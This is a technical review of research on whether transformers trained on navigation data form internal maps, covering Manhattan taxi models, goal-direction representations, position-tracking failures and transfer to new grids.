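To make the inconsistency visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's routes imply. They sampled a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. A program then traced the routes on a map that started with the real intersections but no streets. When a move matched a real street, the program drew that street. When the model moved in a direction with no real street, the program drew a new one to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection that let it follow the rest of the route for longest. In the main version, no street could span more than half a mile, and no intersection could have more than four exits.

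The map from the random-walk model had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross other streets. The program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. Random pairs are harder than the usual test pairs, and about 20% of this model's routes between them were invalid. But maps drawn from 50,000 routes between more typical pairs also contained false streets.

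A model with a perfect map might produce a few false streets by occasionally giving the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed direction labels at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's was, so isolated errors cannot account for the model's map.

The control doesn't test what happens when a model loses track of its position. In a corrupted route, only one label is wrong and the later moves continue from the true next corner, so the drawing program will usually join two corners that really are neighbours. If a model loses track of its position, all its later moves may suit a different part of the city, and the program will draw a street from the true position to somewhere those moves fit. One such error could therefore add a long, impossible street, even if the model was following a correct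 map.

### What a model carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task about the same world. If the model has learned the world's states, a few examples should be enough for it to treat inputs that share a state alike. The researchers call this test an inductive-bias probe, although it trains the whole model on new labels rather than reading a variable from its activations.

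Their simplest world is a line of five positions. A sequence lists moves to the left, moves to the right and pauses, and the state is the final position. After training a model to predict legal moves, the researchers gave each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled sequences. They then recorded its predictions $\hat y$ for new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels, starting each time from the same pretrained model, and compared pairs of sequences $x$ and $x'$:

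$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat y(x) = \hat y(x') \mid \text{same state})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\hat y(x) = \hat y(x') \mid \text{different states})$$

R-IB measures whether the model makes the same predictions for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ when the states differ. Since two different positions share a random label half the time, the researchers rescaled both scores so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

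On the line, the transformer always made a legal top prediction but scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a single running state, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, where the state is the whole board, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no game training, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on games made the model worse at telling boards apart.

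The researchers suspected that models merge states with the same legal next moves, so they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states that share their legal moves and for pairs that do not. On the line, the transformer scored 0.63 for pairs that share legal moves and 0.71 for pairs that do not. In Othello, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five architectures they tested scored significantly lower for pairs that share legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba, another type of model, to reconstruct Othello boards, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

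Distance could also explain the result on the line. The three middle positions share the same legal moves, but they are also close together. Pairs among them are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A model that distinguished every position but gave similar labels to nearby ones could show the same gap. Othello has no such simple geometry, so its results are better evidence of merging. Even there the merging was partial. When the researchers fine-tuned models to predict which player had more pieces, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

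This method can also miss a world model that differs in kind from the one the researcher specifies. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the encoding of positions as thousands of separate tokens with no built-in order. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates. When the transformers received only the last two positions, linear probes could read the forces from them almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$). When they received 100 positions, the probes read the forces less well (about 0.9) but recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. A model given 100 positions might therefore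 fail a test based on forces even though it represents the geometry of the orbits accurately.

### From fragile behaviour to an incoherent map

The argument that the taxi models have incoherent maps can be set out in four steps:

1. The models accept different continuations after routes that lead to the same state, and no single plausible street map fits all their routes.
2. A model that behaves this way has not recovered the street map in its outputs.
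3. If the network contained an accurate map, its outputs would fit that map.
4. Therefore, the network does not contain an accurate map.

The experiments support step 1, although its severity depends on the threshold and route length. Step 2 follows from the definition Vafa and colleagues use, in which recovering a world means generating exactly the sequences it allows. This result is important whatever the network contains, because anyone who relies on the model for directions needs correct outputs.

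Step 3 is the premise that behaviour alone cannot support. It assumes that a network with an accurate map also keeps track of its position, identifies the legal moves there, and does both reliably on unfamiliar routes. A navigation program with a perfect street map but a position sensor that is occasionally a block off would sometimes propose illegal turns and treat two routes to the same corner differently. A map reconstructed from its routes would also contain false streets.

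The compression test is especially sensitive to errors of position. A model with a perfect map would fail if it misjudged its position after one of the routes, while a model with one false street on its map could still pass by placing both routes at the same corner and accepting the same continuations after each. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes being given one map of Manhattan after a right turn and a completely different one after a left turn. That describes the outputs fairly, but a model with a single map could produce the same effect if it tracked its position unreliably.

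A model's outputs can help distinguish a false street in its map from an error about its position. A false street should reappear whenever the model reaches that corner, while a position error should depend on the route it took there. But a model could also lose its place at the same corner every time, so a consistent error would not prove that the map contains a false street. Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful street map inside the random-walk model, so step 3 was wrong for that model.

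## A representation of the direction to the goal in the taxi model

Beckmann and colleagues found a nearly complete map of Manhattan's intersections inside the taxi model trained on random walks, and a separate representation of the direction from the taxi to its goal. They edited both and showed that the model uses them to choose its moves. Most of its illegal turns happen when it loses track of its position on the map, under conditions rare in its training data.

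The model has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Its route tokens are compass directions, so it has to compute its own position.

### Intersections and streets

The researchers identified intersections by matching layer 18 activations to the average activation for each intersection. In held-out rides, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the intersections, and the lowest accuracy for any intersection was 77.8%.

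To test whether the model uses this position, they "teleported" the taxi between two intersections that are both one move from the goal:

```
X --- D
      |
      T
```

Suppose the taxi is at X and its goal is D, so the right move is east. From T, the right move would be north. The edit changes the activations at the latest move token, in layer 11 only, by adding the direction for T and subtracting the one for X:

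$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + 1.5\,\mathbf{u}_T - 1.5\,\mathbf{u}_X$$

If the model uses its encoded position, it should now go north. In 200 such scenes, the model chose the right move for T 93.0% of the time. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8.0% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. They then tested the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes, about six per intersection. It worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of intersections, and at least once for 99.3%.

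A street map must specify where each move leads as well as list the intersections. In the street steering test, the researchers gave the model a four-token prompt and replaced its first three states with averages over many rides, which removed any particular route. They added the direction for one intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next position. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and in the top five for 93.3%.

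A second test used eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe used the model's state during an ordinary ride to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by moving in that direction, whether or not it went that way. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

The steering test is better evidence than the probe that the model itself computes where a move leads. If neighbouring intersections differ by a similar vector across much of the map, a probe could learn "one block north" even if the model never used that relation. However, the steering test may miss streets that the model encodes, because the artificial prompt supplies only one past position. In one training run, the steering test's top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while the probe score rose from 72.4%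 to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on the steering test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that the model encodes streets.

The intersection directions also reflect geography. A linear readout fitted to 80% of them predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.988. The same readout on an untrained network gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so training accounts for only part of the fit. The researchers did not test whether the model uses these coordinates.

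### Keeping track of position

The model could recount all its moves from the origin at every step, or it could update a position it had already computed. To find out which it does, the researchers removed position information from the states at past moves, on rides of 27 to 34 moves, and then tried to decode the current intersection:

| Past positions the model could use | Current intersection decoded correctly |
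|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Last 20 | 99.2% |
| Last 6 | 91.7% |
| Last 1 | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Removing information about past moves left accuracy at 99.0%. The model therefore mostly carries its position forward, using several recent position estimates at once. On rides of two to four moves, accuracy was still 69.2% without past positions, probably because the model can add up a few moves directly from the origin.

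Using several past estimates gives the model some protection against a single mistake. When the model misplaced the taxi by two or more intersections and then recovered on the next move, the previous three positions were enough for the correct answer only 43.5% of the time, compared with 74% on matched rides without a mistake. To recover, the model relied on older positions from before the error.

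### How to build the goal compass

To choose an exit, a taxi needs information about the goal as well as the current intersection and its exits. The model represents the bearing from the taxi to the goal as an angle in a two-dimensional plane of the residual stream, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass.

They built the plane from 6,000 training rides. From each state they first subtracted the average of all states at the same intersection. A taxi near the northern tip of Manhattan usually has its goal to the south, so without this step the average for "goal to the south" would partly mean "taxi in the north". They then sorted the states into 16 bins by the bearing of the goal, averaged each bin, and centred the averages to get a vector $\boldsymbol\mu_b$ for each bin. Two weighted sums give the axes:

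$$\mathbf{v}_{\cos} = \sum_{b=1}^{16} \cos(\theta_b)\,\boldsymbol\mu_b, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\sin} = \sum_{b=1}^{16} \sin(\theta_b)\,\boldsymbol\mu_b$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the bearing at the centre of bin $b$. With only four bins, the first axis would be the average for north minus the average for south, and the second would be east minus west. To read a new state, the researchers subtracted a fixed mean, scaled both axes to length 1 and took the angle:

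$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\sin},\ \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\cos})$$

On 3,000 held-out rides, the median error at layer 16 was 18.1°, compared with the 90° expected from random guesses. The test left out states fewer than three moves from the goal.

The most likely explanation for the plane's accuracy is that the model itself computes where the goal lies relative to the taxi. A plane that encoded only the next move could hardly be this accurate, because random walks often step away from where they will end. The plane also cannot encode only the goal's place on the map, because its reading would then be the same wherever the taxi was. The axes are unlikely to combine the goal's place with a separate code for the taxi's position, because the first subtraction removed what states at the same intersection have in common.

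Representing the direction to the goal can help a model predict the next token, even when it is trained on random walks. Each prompt includes the intersection where the walk ended, and moves towards that intersection are somewhat more likely than moves away from it, especially when few moves remain.

### Steering and removing the compass

To test whether the model follows the compass, the researchers replaced the compass reading in layer 15 with a chosen bearing at every move, for up to 12 moves. Across 16 bearings, the median angle between the chosen bearing and the direction of travel was again 18.1°. The street grid accounts for little of this error, since the best route of 12 legal moves would have missed the chosen bearing by a median of only 1.0°. The model followed the compass most closely along Manhattan's long axis.

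The steering edit is large. The vector it adds is as long as everything else in the residual stream at that point, so it may produce activations that never occur in normal rides. Ablation avoids that problem by only taking something away. The researchers removed the compass plane at layer 18, let the model generate up to 128 moves, and counted a ride as successful if it passed through the goal:

| Moves from start to goal | Intact model | Random plane removed | Compass removed |
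|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 98% | 38% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 94% | 23% |

Without the representation of the direction to the goal, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal at every distance, but the taxi no longer headed for its destination.

Some of the remaining successes are probably luck, because a taxi that wanders for 128 moves will often pass through a goal a few blocks away. Without a success rate for aimless wandering, the 23% does not show whether the model has another way to find distant goals. The edit also affected only one layer, and later layers could still get the destination from the prompt.

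### Legal moves and moves towards the goal

The ablation suggests that separate mechanisms determine which moves are legal and which lead towards the goal. Beckmann and colleagues examined this division by applying the logit lens to the intersection directions at layer 32. Legal moves scored about +12 and illegal ones about −4, but the scores for legal moves towards the goal and legal moves away from it differed by only 0.11.

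For the compass, they set its reading towards the goal and then away from it. This changed the gap between legal moves towards the goal and legal moves away from it by 1.94. A gap of $x$ between two logits multiplies the odds by $e^x$. Taken at face value, the intersection directions make a legal move about nine million times as likely as an illegal one, while turning the compass around changes the odds between two legal moves by a factor of about seven. The comparison is rough because the first figures come from reading vectors and the last from editing them. Still, the model's preferences have roughly the form

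$$\text{score}(m) \approx L(v, m) + C(\theta, m)$$

where $L$ depends on the current intersection $v$ and $C$ on the bearing $\theta$ of the goal.

The rule that Khona and colleagues extracted from their one-layer model is a similar sum, but its goal term reflects distances in the graph. The taxi model's goal term uses a direction on the map, which can lead into dead ends. Because the model samples its moves and the goal term only changes their probabilities, a taxi that enters a dead end can leave it and later take another exit.

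This representation is much more compact than a table of next moves, because the model uses the same two axes for every pair of current intersection and goal. The model still has to store some information about each intersection to compute the bearing.

### When to stop and how directly to travel

The direction to the goal does not indicate when the taxi has arrived. To find a feature that does, the researchers compared the same ride state with two different goals, one at the current intersection and one at least 15 moves away. The difference between the average activations gave an at-goal direction that separated held-out cases with 100% accuracy at layer 20, and adding it away from the goal made the model stop. In long rides that the model generated itself, the feature was active at 93% of correct stops but in only 13% of rides that stopped in the wrong place or hit the length limit, so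 it is not a general stop signal.

Arrival is also ambiguous in this training data, because a random walk can pass through its destination and come back later. The researchers compared states where a ride ended at its goal with states where it passed through the goal and continued. The difference between them, the commit-to-goal direction, controlled how much the model wandered throughout a ride. On starts 10 to 25 moves from the goal, 94.7% of the unedited model's rides ended at the goal, and these averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest path. When the researchers pushed the activations along this direction at every move, the ratio fell to 1.26, and 88.6% of rides still ended at the goal. Pushing in the opposite direction raised the ratio to 4.64 and cut arrivals to 41.7%.

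The model can therefore produce fairly direct routes even though its training routes were random walks. Copying the usual sequences of moves would explain why its routes wander, but not why one edit removes most of the wandering.

### Overlapping intersections

This map would be of little use if the model often misidentified its current intersection. The 4,516 intersection directions overlap heavily, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1°, so a state that strongly represents one intersection also partly activates others.

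A short calculation shows when this causes a mistake. Let $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_n$ be the direction for intersection $n$, scaled to length 1, and let $T$ be the true intersection. After subtracting the overall mean, the state is

$$\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} = s\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_T + \boldsymbol\varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the strength of the position signal and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ is everything else, perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_T$. A wrong intersection $n$ becomes more active than the true one when

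$$\boldsymbol\varepsilon\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}_n > s\,(1 - \hat{\mathbf{u}}_n\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}_T)$$

For a neighbour at 48.1°, the bracketed term is 0.33. At a strong signal of 509, the level to which the researchers later restored weak signals, noise along the wrong direction would have to exceed about 169 to cause a slip. At a signal of 244, typical of one kind of failure, the threshold falls to about 81. Slips become more likely as the signal weakens, the noise grows and the overlap increases.

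Intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to be represented by similar directions, a pattern that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. As a result, some of the model's mistakes still produce legal moves. For example, if the model confuses two intersections that both have exits only to the north and east, its next move will still be legal.

The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of intersections had a direction closest to their own group's average. That figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection itself. In a stricter comparison, 61.0% of intersections had exactly the same legal moves as the intersection with the nearest direction. Distance on the map also matters, but less than legal moves do.

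Vafa and colleagues treated a similar grouping of states as a shortcoming, since a model that merges states does not fully represent the world. In the taxi model, the grouping coexists with an accurate map and seems to limit the damage from slips. When the model recovered from a slip, the wrong intersection typically shared all the legal moves of the true one. In a large class of illegal moves, it shared only a third of the true intersection's legal moves. This is good evidence that the grouping helps, although nobody has trained a comparable model without it to measure the benefit.

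### Why the model leaves the streets

The stress test, which supplied the routes for Vafa and colleagues' reconstructed map, tests the model when the position signal is weak. Its starts and goals are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in rides like those used for training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the stress-test rides.

Illegal moves are most common when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. These states make up 0.1% of all states in ordinary held-out rides but 5.4% in the stress test, where they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. They are rare because no walk in the training data built by Vafa and colleagues had more than 100 moves. After 60 moves, at most 40 remained, and a random walk of 40 moves seldom ends 20 moves from where it started.

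In ordinary rides, the position signal weakens with distance from the goal but strengthens as the ride goes on. Under the stress test, it drops sharply when the ride is long and the goal is still far, and noise grows with the length of the ride. Changing only the destination in the prompt, from a nearby intersection to a distant one, weakened the signal in 86.5% of 800 cases. Beckmann and colleagues think the model learned this adjustment, but they don't know what purpose it serves.

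They sorted 1,681 illegal moves from the stress test into types, and measured how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared when they removed the noise among the position directions:

| Type | Share of illegal moves | State of the position code | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | An unrelated intersection is most active | 63% |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | An overlapping but wrong intersection is most active | 80% |
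| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones still promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | A feature that promotes stopping is active and noise is high | 74% |

Nearly all the rest were unlucky draws of moves to which the model gave almost no probability.

Adding the direction of a wrong intersection that was already partly active also caused the failures in a test on 400 clean states from long rides. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. A random direction of the same strength had this effect in 12% of cases, and the direction of the true intersection never did.

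Detours cause the same problem gradually. A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal. But the move the model ranks lowest usually points away from the goal, so repeatedly forcing that move makes the ride long and unlikely. States in which the taxi had made at least 40 moves and had at least 20 left made up 32.3% of those in the detour test, compared with 0.4% in ordinary rides.

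For each of 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, the researchers decoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The model usually lost its place later, during the long continuations. A low compression score for this model therefore doesn't show that it confused the two routes at the point where they met.

### How much a stronger position signal repairs

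If the model has an accurate map and errs only in tracking its position, supplying the true position should improve its performance. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction of the correct intersection at layer 11 after every move and repeated the three behavioural tests. In their detour test, which forced moves 75% of the time, the baseline was 63.1%, compared with 51% in the original run.

| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall repaired |
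|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that stop at the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The gains would be hard to explain if the model's map were wrong, because a correct position on a false map would still lead to illegal turns. But the edit repaired only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Some detour failures are stops at the wrong place rather than illegal moves, and in a larger run 10.7% of rides ended this way.

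The unrepaired part may also contain more position errors than these figures suggest, because the researchers added a fixed amount of signal at one layer and removed none of the noise, which had a large effect in the failure analysis. The edit helps diagnose errors but is not a practical repair, because it relies on an outside program to supply the taxi's position.

### Different routes, different representations

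Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the models trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. They added two smaller models from Teoh and colleagues, both trained on random walks. The compass column gives the median error when they steered each model:

| Training | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection, by probe | Compass error | Detour success |
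|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The models trained on shortest paths represent the direction to the goal almost as well as the other models do, even though their current intersection is hard to decode. This would explain why they can navigate well on familiar kinds of route but fail after a wrong turn. The direction to the goal helps a model on a normal shortest route, but after an unusual detour the model also needs an accurate representation of its position.

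A plane that encoded a preferred next move could also pass the steering test, because the next move on a shortest route usually agrees with the goal's bearing. The low decoding scores also depend partly on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-paths model, a trained linear probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for matching to averages, so the model contains more position information than the table suggests. But teleportation succeeded less often with the probe's directions (20.5%) than with those from the averages (35.5%).

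Among the random-walk models, the small ones behave better than the large one, although their maps score about the same. Under stress, the large model misplaced the taxi at 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the small model trained in the ordinary way. The small models had six passes through the data instead of one, which may explain part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues also found that adding layers helped a great deal on this task, while widening the residual stream hardly mattered. Their models had 48 layers and a residual stream only 384 numbers wide.

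### Next-latent prediction

The last model in the table learned from an additional objective. In next-latent prediction, a small helper network receives the transformer's final-layer state $\mathbf{h}_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the transformer's next state:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{t+1} = \mathbf{h}_t + f(\mathbf{h}_t, x_{t+1})$$

Training penalises the difference between $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{t+1}$ and the actual $\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$, and also the difference between the next-token probabilities that the two states produce. For the taxi task, Teoh and colleagues repeated the prediction up to eight steps ahead. The helper is not needed after training.

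An ordinary transformer has little need to keep everything relevant in its latest state, because attention lets it look up old tokens again. Teoh and colleagues proved that if a model predicts both the next token and its own next state perfectly, each state must be a "belief state", which contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. From such a state, one can predict a token, compute the next state, and repeat until the end of the sequence. For the taxi, the state would have to include the current intersection and the destination.

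The method had its clearest effect on streets. The probe for the next intersection improved from 81.9% to 94.8%, which makes sense because a model must predict where a move leads to predict its state after the move. Slips fell from 0.56% to 0.24% of steps, but the model recovered within five moves from a smaller share of them (77.4%, down from 91.2%).

The behavioural gains were smaller. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, compression rose from 0.523 to 0.556 and detour success rose by one percentage point. Teoh and colleagues reported larger gains, but they tested only goals within 50 moves, which avoids many of the states where localisation fails.

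### The order in which capacities emerge

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a small random-walk model themselves and measured it at 12 points during 300,000 updates. Four of them show the pattern:

| Training step | Legal moves read from intersection averages | Compass error | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Stress rides without an illegal move | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
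| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

The model learned legal moves and the direction to the goal first, and learned to represent positions reliably later. Affordance packing, the grouping of intersections by their available exits, also rose early. At its peak, 98.3% of intersections were closest to their own group's average, but this fell to 89.0% as the directions representing the intersections spread apart. The model seems to have grouped intersections by their exits before it learned to tell the members of each group apart.

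The gap between legal moves and position is partly due to how the researchers measured them. They read legal moves from an average over many visits, which cancels out errors on single visits, but decoded position one visit at a time. At step 1,500, the averages gave the right exits for most intersections, yet almost no long ride stayed on the streets. The strict 90% threshold also makes position appear to emerge later than it did. By step 3,000, the researchers could decode 80.4% of intersections correctly on at least half of visits, but only 21.8% on at least 90% of visits.

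Khona and colleagues' models also learned legal moves before they could reach goals, but the latest token gave their position. The taxi model had to compute its position, and its behavioural scores improved mainly as localisation became reliable.

The training run also showed a weakness in the compression test. At step 200 the model scored 0.404, close to its final score of 0.484, although only 1.8% of its stress rides avoided illegal moves. A model can pass by accepting the same wrong continuations after both routes, so a high score means little unless the model can also navigate.

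### One city and a straight-line direction

All these results come from one street map, and the emergence results come from one training run. The compass represents a bearing, not the number of moves to the goal. To find out whether the model also stores that number, researchers would need to test places where moving toward the goal doesn't reduce the number of moves left, such as a dead-end street that points straight at the destination. Beckmann and colleagues did not report such a test.

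The evidence that the model reuses what it learned is strong within Manhattan, where the same intersection directions and the same two compass axes work across many routes and goals. But each intersection direction corresponds to a particular place in Manhattan, so the model would have none for another city's intersections. Even if the compass could work in another city, using it would first require the positions of the taxi and the goal on the new map.

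## Whether learned navigation carries over to new maps

A new map is the strictest test of whether a model can reuse what it has learned, because the routes and distances it has stored don't apply there. The model has to work out the links from its prompt and then use them, whereas Khona and colleagues' chains only put known graphs in a new order.

A map can be new in its node names or in its layout. Suppose a model trains on many copies of one grid, each with different node names. Its weights can store the grid's geometry, such as the fact that going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. On the next copy, it only has to match each name to a place. The model is reusing what it learned about the grid, but that would not be enough in a maze with walls in unfamiliar places. Several of the experiments below change the names much more than the layout.

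### Three models on renamed grids

Baumgartner and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on a million examples each. Every training grid was four by four, so the layout never changed, but each grid had new node names.

The foraging model learned to predict the next step of random walks. The Hamiltonian model received a walk that visited all 16 nodes exactly once (a Hamiltonian path), followed by a start and a goal, and had to produce a shortest path between them. The third model was the Hamiltonian model fine-tuned on the same task with random walks instead of Hamiltonian paths. These random walks always included every node that could be on a shortest path from the start to the goal.

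| | Foraging | Hamiltonian | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Next step of a walk | Shortest path to a goal | Shortest path to a goal |
| Walk in each example | 120 random steps | 16 nodes, each visited once | 10–50 random steps |
| Part of the text that counts towards the loss | Whole walk | Route only | Route only |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 12 | 12, then 20 more |

On five-by-five grids, the foraging model's next-step accuracy was 98.3%. The Hamiltonian model was perfect on its training task, but on the larger grids it solved 3.6% of routes from one edge to the opposite edge. These routes need four moves in the same direction, which is impossible on a four-by-four grid. The fine-tuned model solved 78% of them. It averaged 42.2% over all routes on five-by-five grids and 17.4% on six-by-six grids.

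Accuracy fell sharply as the distance between nodes grew. On the five-by-five grids, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 95% for neighbouring nodes to 22% for nodes eight moves apart, and the Hamiltonian model's fell from 83% to zero by a distance of seven. No two nodes in a four-by-four grid are more than six moves apart, so the longest routes were new in length as well as in layout.

### A next step without a goal

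The foraging model, which had no goal to reach, transferred much better than the two models with goals, but their scores measure different abilities. The foraging model only has to output a legal move and the node it leads to. Turning back to the previous node is always legal, so a program that always turned back would score 100% on a grid of any size.

The foraging model does not simply turn back, at least on long walks. Baumgartner and colleagues measured how much it favours reversing its last move by comparing the logit $z$ of that move, $d_{\text{rev}}$, with the average for the other legal moves:

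$$B = z(d_{\text{rev}}) - \operatorname{mean}_{d \neq d_{\text{rev}}} z(d)$$

With two or three steps of context, $B$ was 0.114 and accuracy was 100%. At about 11 steps, $B$ had fallen to 0.029 and accuracy to 71%. Beyond 30 steps, $B$ approached zero and accuracy was above 96%. The researchers suggest that the model starts with a simple heuristic, reversing the last move, and switches to a map once it has enough information.

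An ideal predictor would also favour reversing at first. After one move east from a random node of a four-by-four grid, going back west is certain to be legal, but any other move might run off the edge. The ideal predictor would give west a probability of about 34%, east 21%, and north and south 23% each. At a node with four exits, this gives $B \approx 0.4$, which is larger than the model's bias. The model's early preference may therefore be sound inference from limited information rather than a crude shortcut. The dip at 11 steps is harder to explain this way, since turning back was still legal.

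Supplying the direction and asking only for the node gives better evidence of a map. In this test, the foraging model predicted the right node every time. It also completed loops, which suggests it detected that the path had returned to an earlier place. A model could complete loops by copying the first name in the prompt, but copying would not explain why patching in a direction almost always moved the prediction to the matching neighbour.

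Errors that build up over a route do not explain the gap between the models either, since a model that got each step right 98.3% of the time would still complete 93% of four-step routes. Choosing a step that leads to the goal is harder than choosing a legal one.

### Coordinates in the middle layers

Linear probes predicted a node's grid coordinates from the foraging model's activations, with $R^2$ rising from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular. In the last two layers, nodes clustered by their available exits instead. Each corner had its own cluster, edge nodes clustered by the moves they allowed, and the four central nodes formed a single cluster. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping by exits in the taxi model.

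Also at layer 8, the foraging model stopped needing the past direction tokens to complete longer loops. Loops of two moves, out and back, need much less processing. Accuracy on these was already 65% when the researchers removed the direction tokens at layer 1, and 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend from the direction token to the node before the current one, which is the correct answer when the traveller turns back.

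In the models with goals, accuracy instead recovered gradually as the researchers removed the direction tokens at later layers, and it depended on those tokens in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recalculating positions from the moves rather than storing a finished map.

The experiment does not quite establish that. Zeroing the vector at a direction token deletes all the information the model has stored there, which by the middle layers may include positions or parts of the map. The tests also differed between the two kinds of model. The foraging model had to output one node at the end of a loop, while the others had to generate a whole route, and a route fails if any step is wrong.

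The researchers also found that, in the Hamiltonian model, nodes in mirror-image positions in the top and bottom halves of the grid had nearly identical representations, which they interpreted as a brittle shortcut. But the plots show only the leading components of the activations. The model solved its training task perfectly, which it could not have done if it confused top with bottom, so it must have represented the difference elsewhere.

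The fine-tuned model fits the proposed link between mechanism and transfer least well. It depended on direction tokens in the same way as the Hamiltonian model, yet it solved 78% of the edge-to-edge routes, compared with the Hamiltonian model's 3.6%. Dependence on direction tokens therefore does not explain the Hamiltonian model's failure. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they observed this brittleness in the models' behaviour but did not trace its cause inside the models.

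### Is exploratory training data the reason?

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. They argue that a model trained on random walks has to learn a general map, whereas one trained on shortest paths can do well by learning shortcuts that work only on familiar problems. The taxi models' ranking by training data is consistent with this explanation, but the three grid models also differ in their tasks, losses and context lengths.

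Context length is the simplest alternative explanation for a failure on larger grids. The Hamiltonian model trained only on walks of 16 nodes and scored 0% at every other context length. A walk that visits all of a five-by-five grid has 25 nodes, so a failure there could come from the length of the walk, the size of the grid or both. A 120-step random walk can cover more nodes on a larger grid without getting longer. GPT-2 also learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt, which kept the maze solver Stan from handling longer prompts. *MapFormer* (2025) proposes an architecture in which the position code depends on the input, so that moves can update it and other tokens can leave it unchanged. It argues that models without a suitable built-in structure cannot form internal maps, which would make architecture as important as data.

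The loss also differed. The foraging model received a training signal at every step of a 120-step walk, including each return to an earlier node, where the correct node name depends on the map. The other two models received a signal only on the route, which averages about four nodes, so they had much less feedback for learning to use the map.

The fine-tuned model kept the Hamiltonian model's task and loss, but its walks varied in shape and length, and its transfer improved greatly. This suggests that variety in the walks matters even when the model has a goal, although the additional 20 passes through the data may also have helped.

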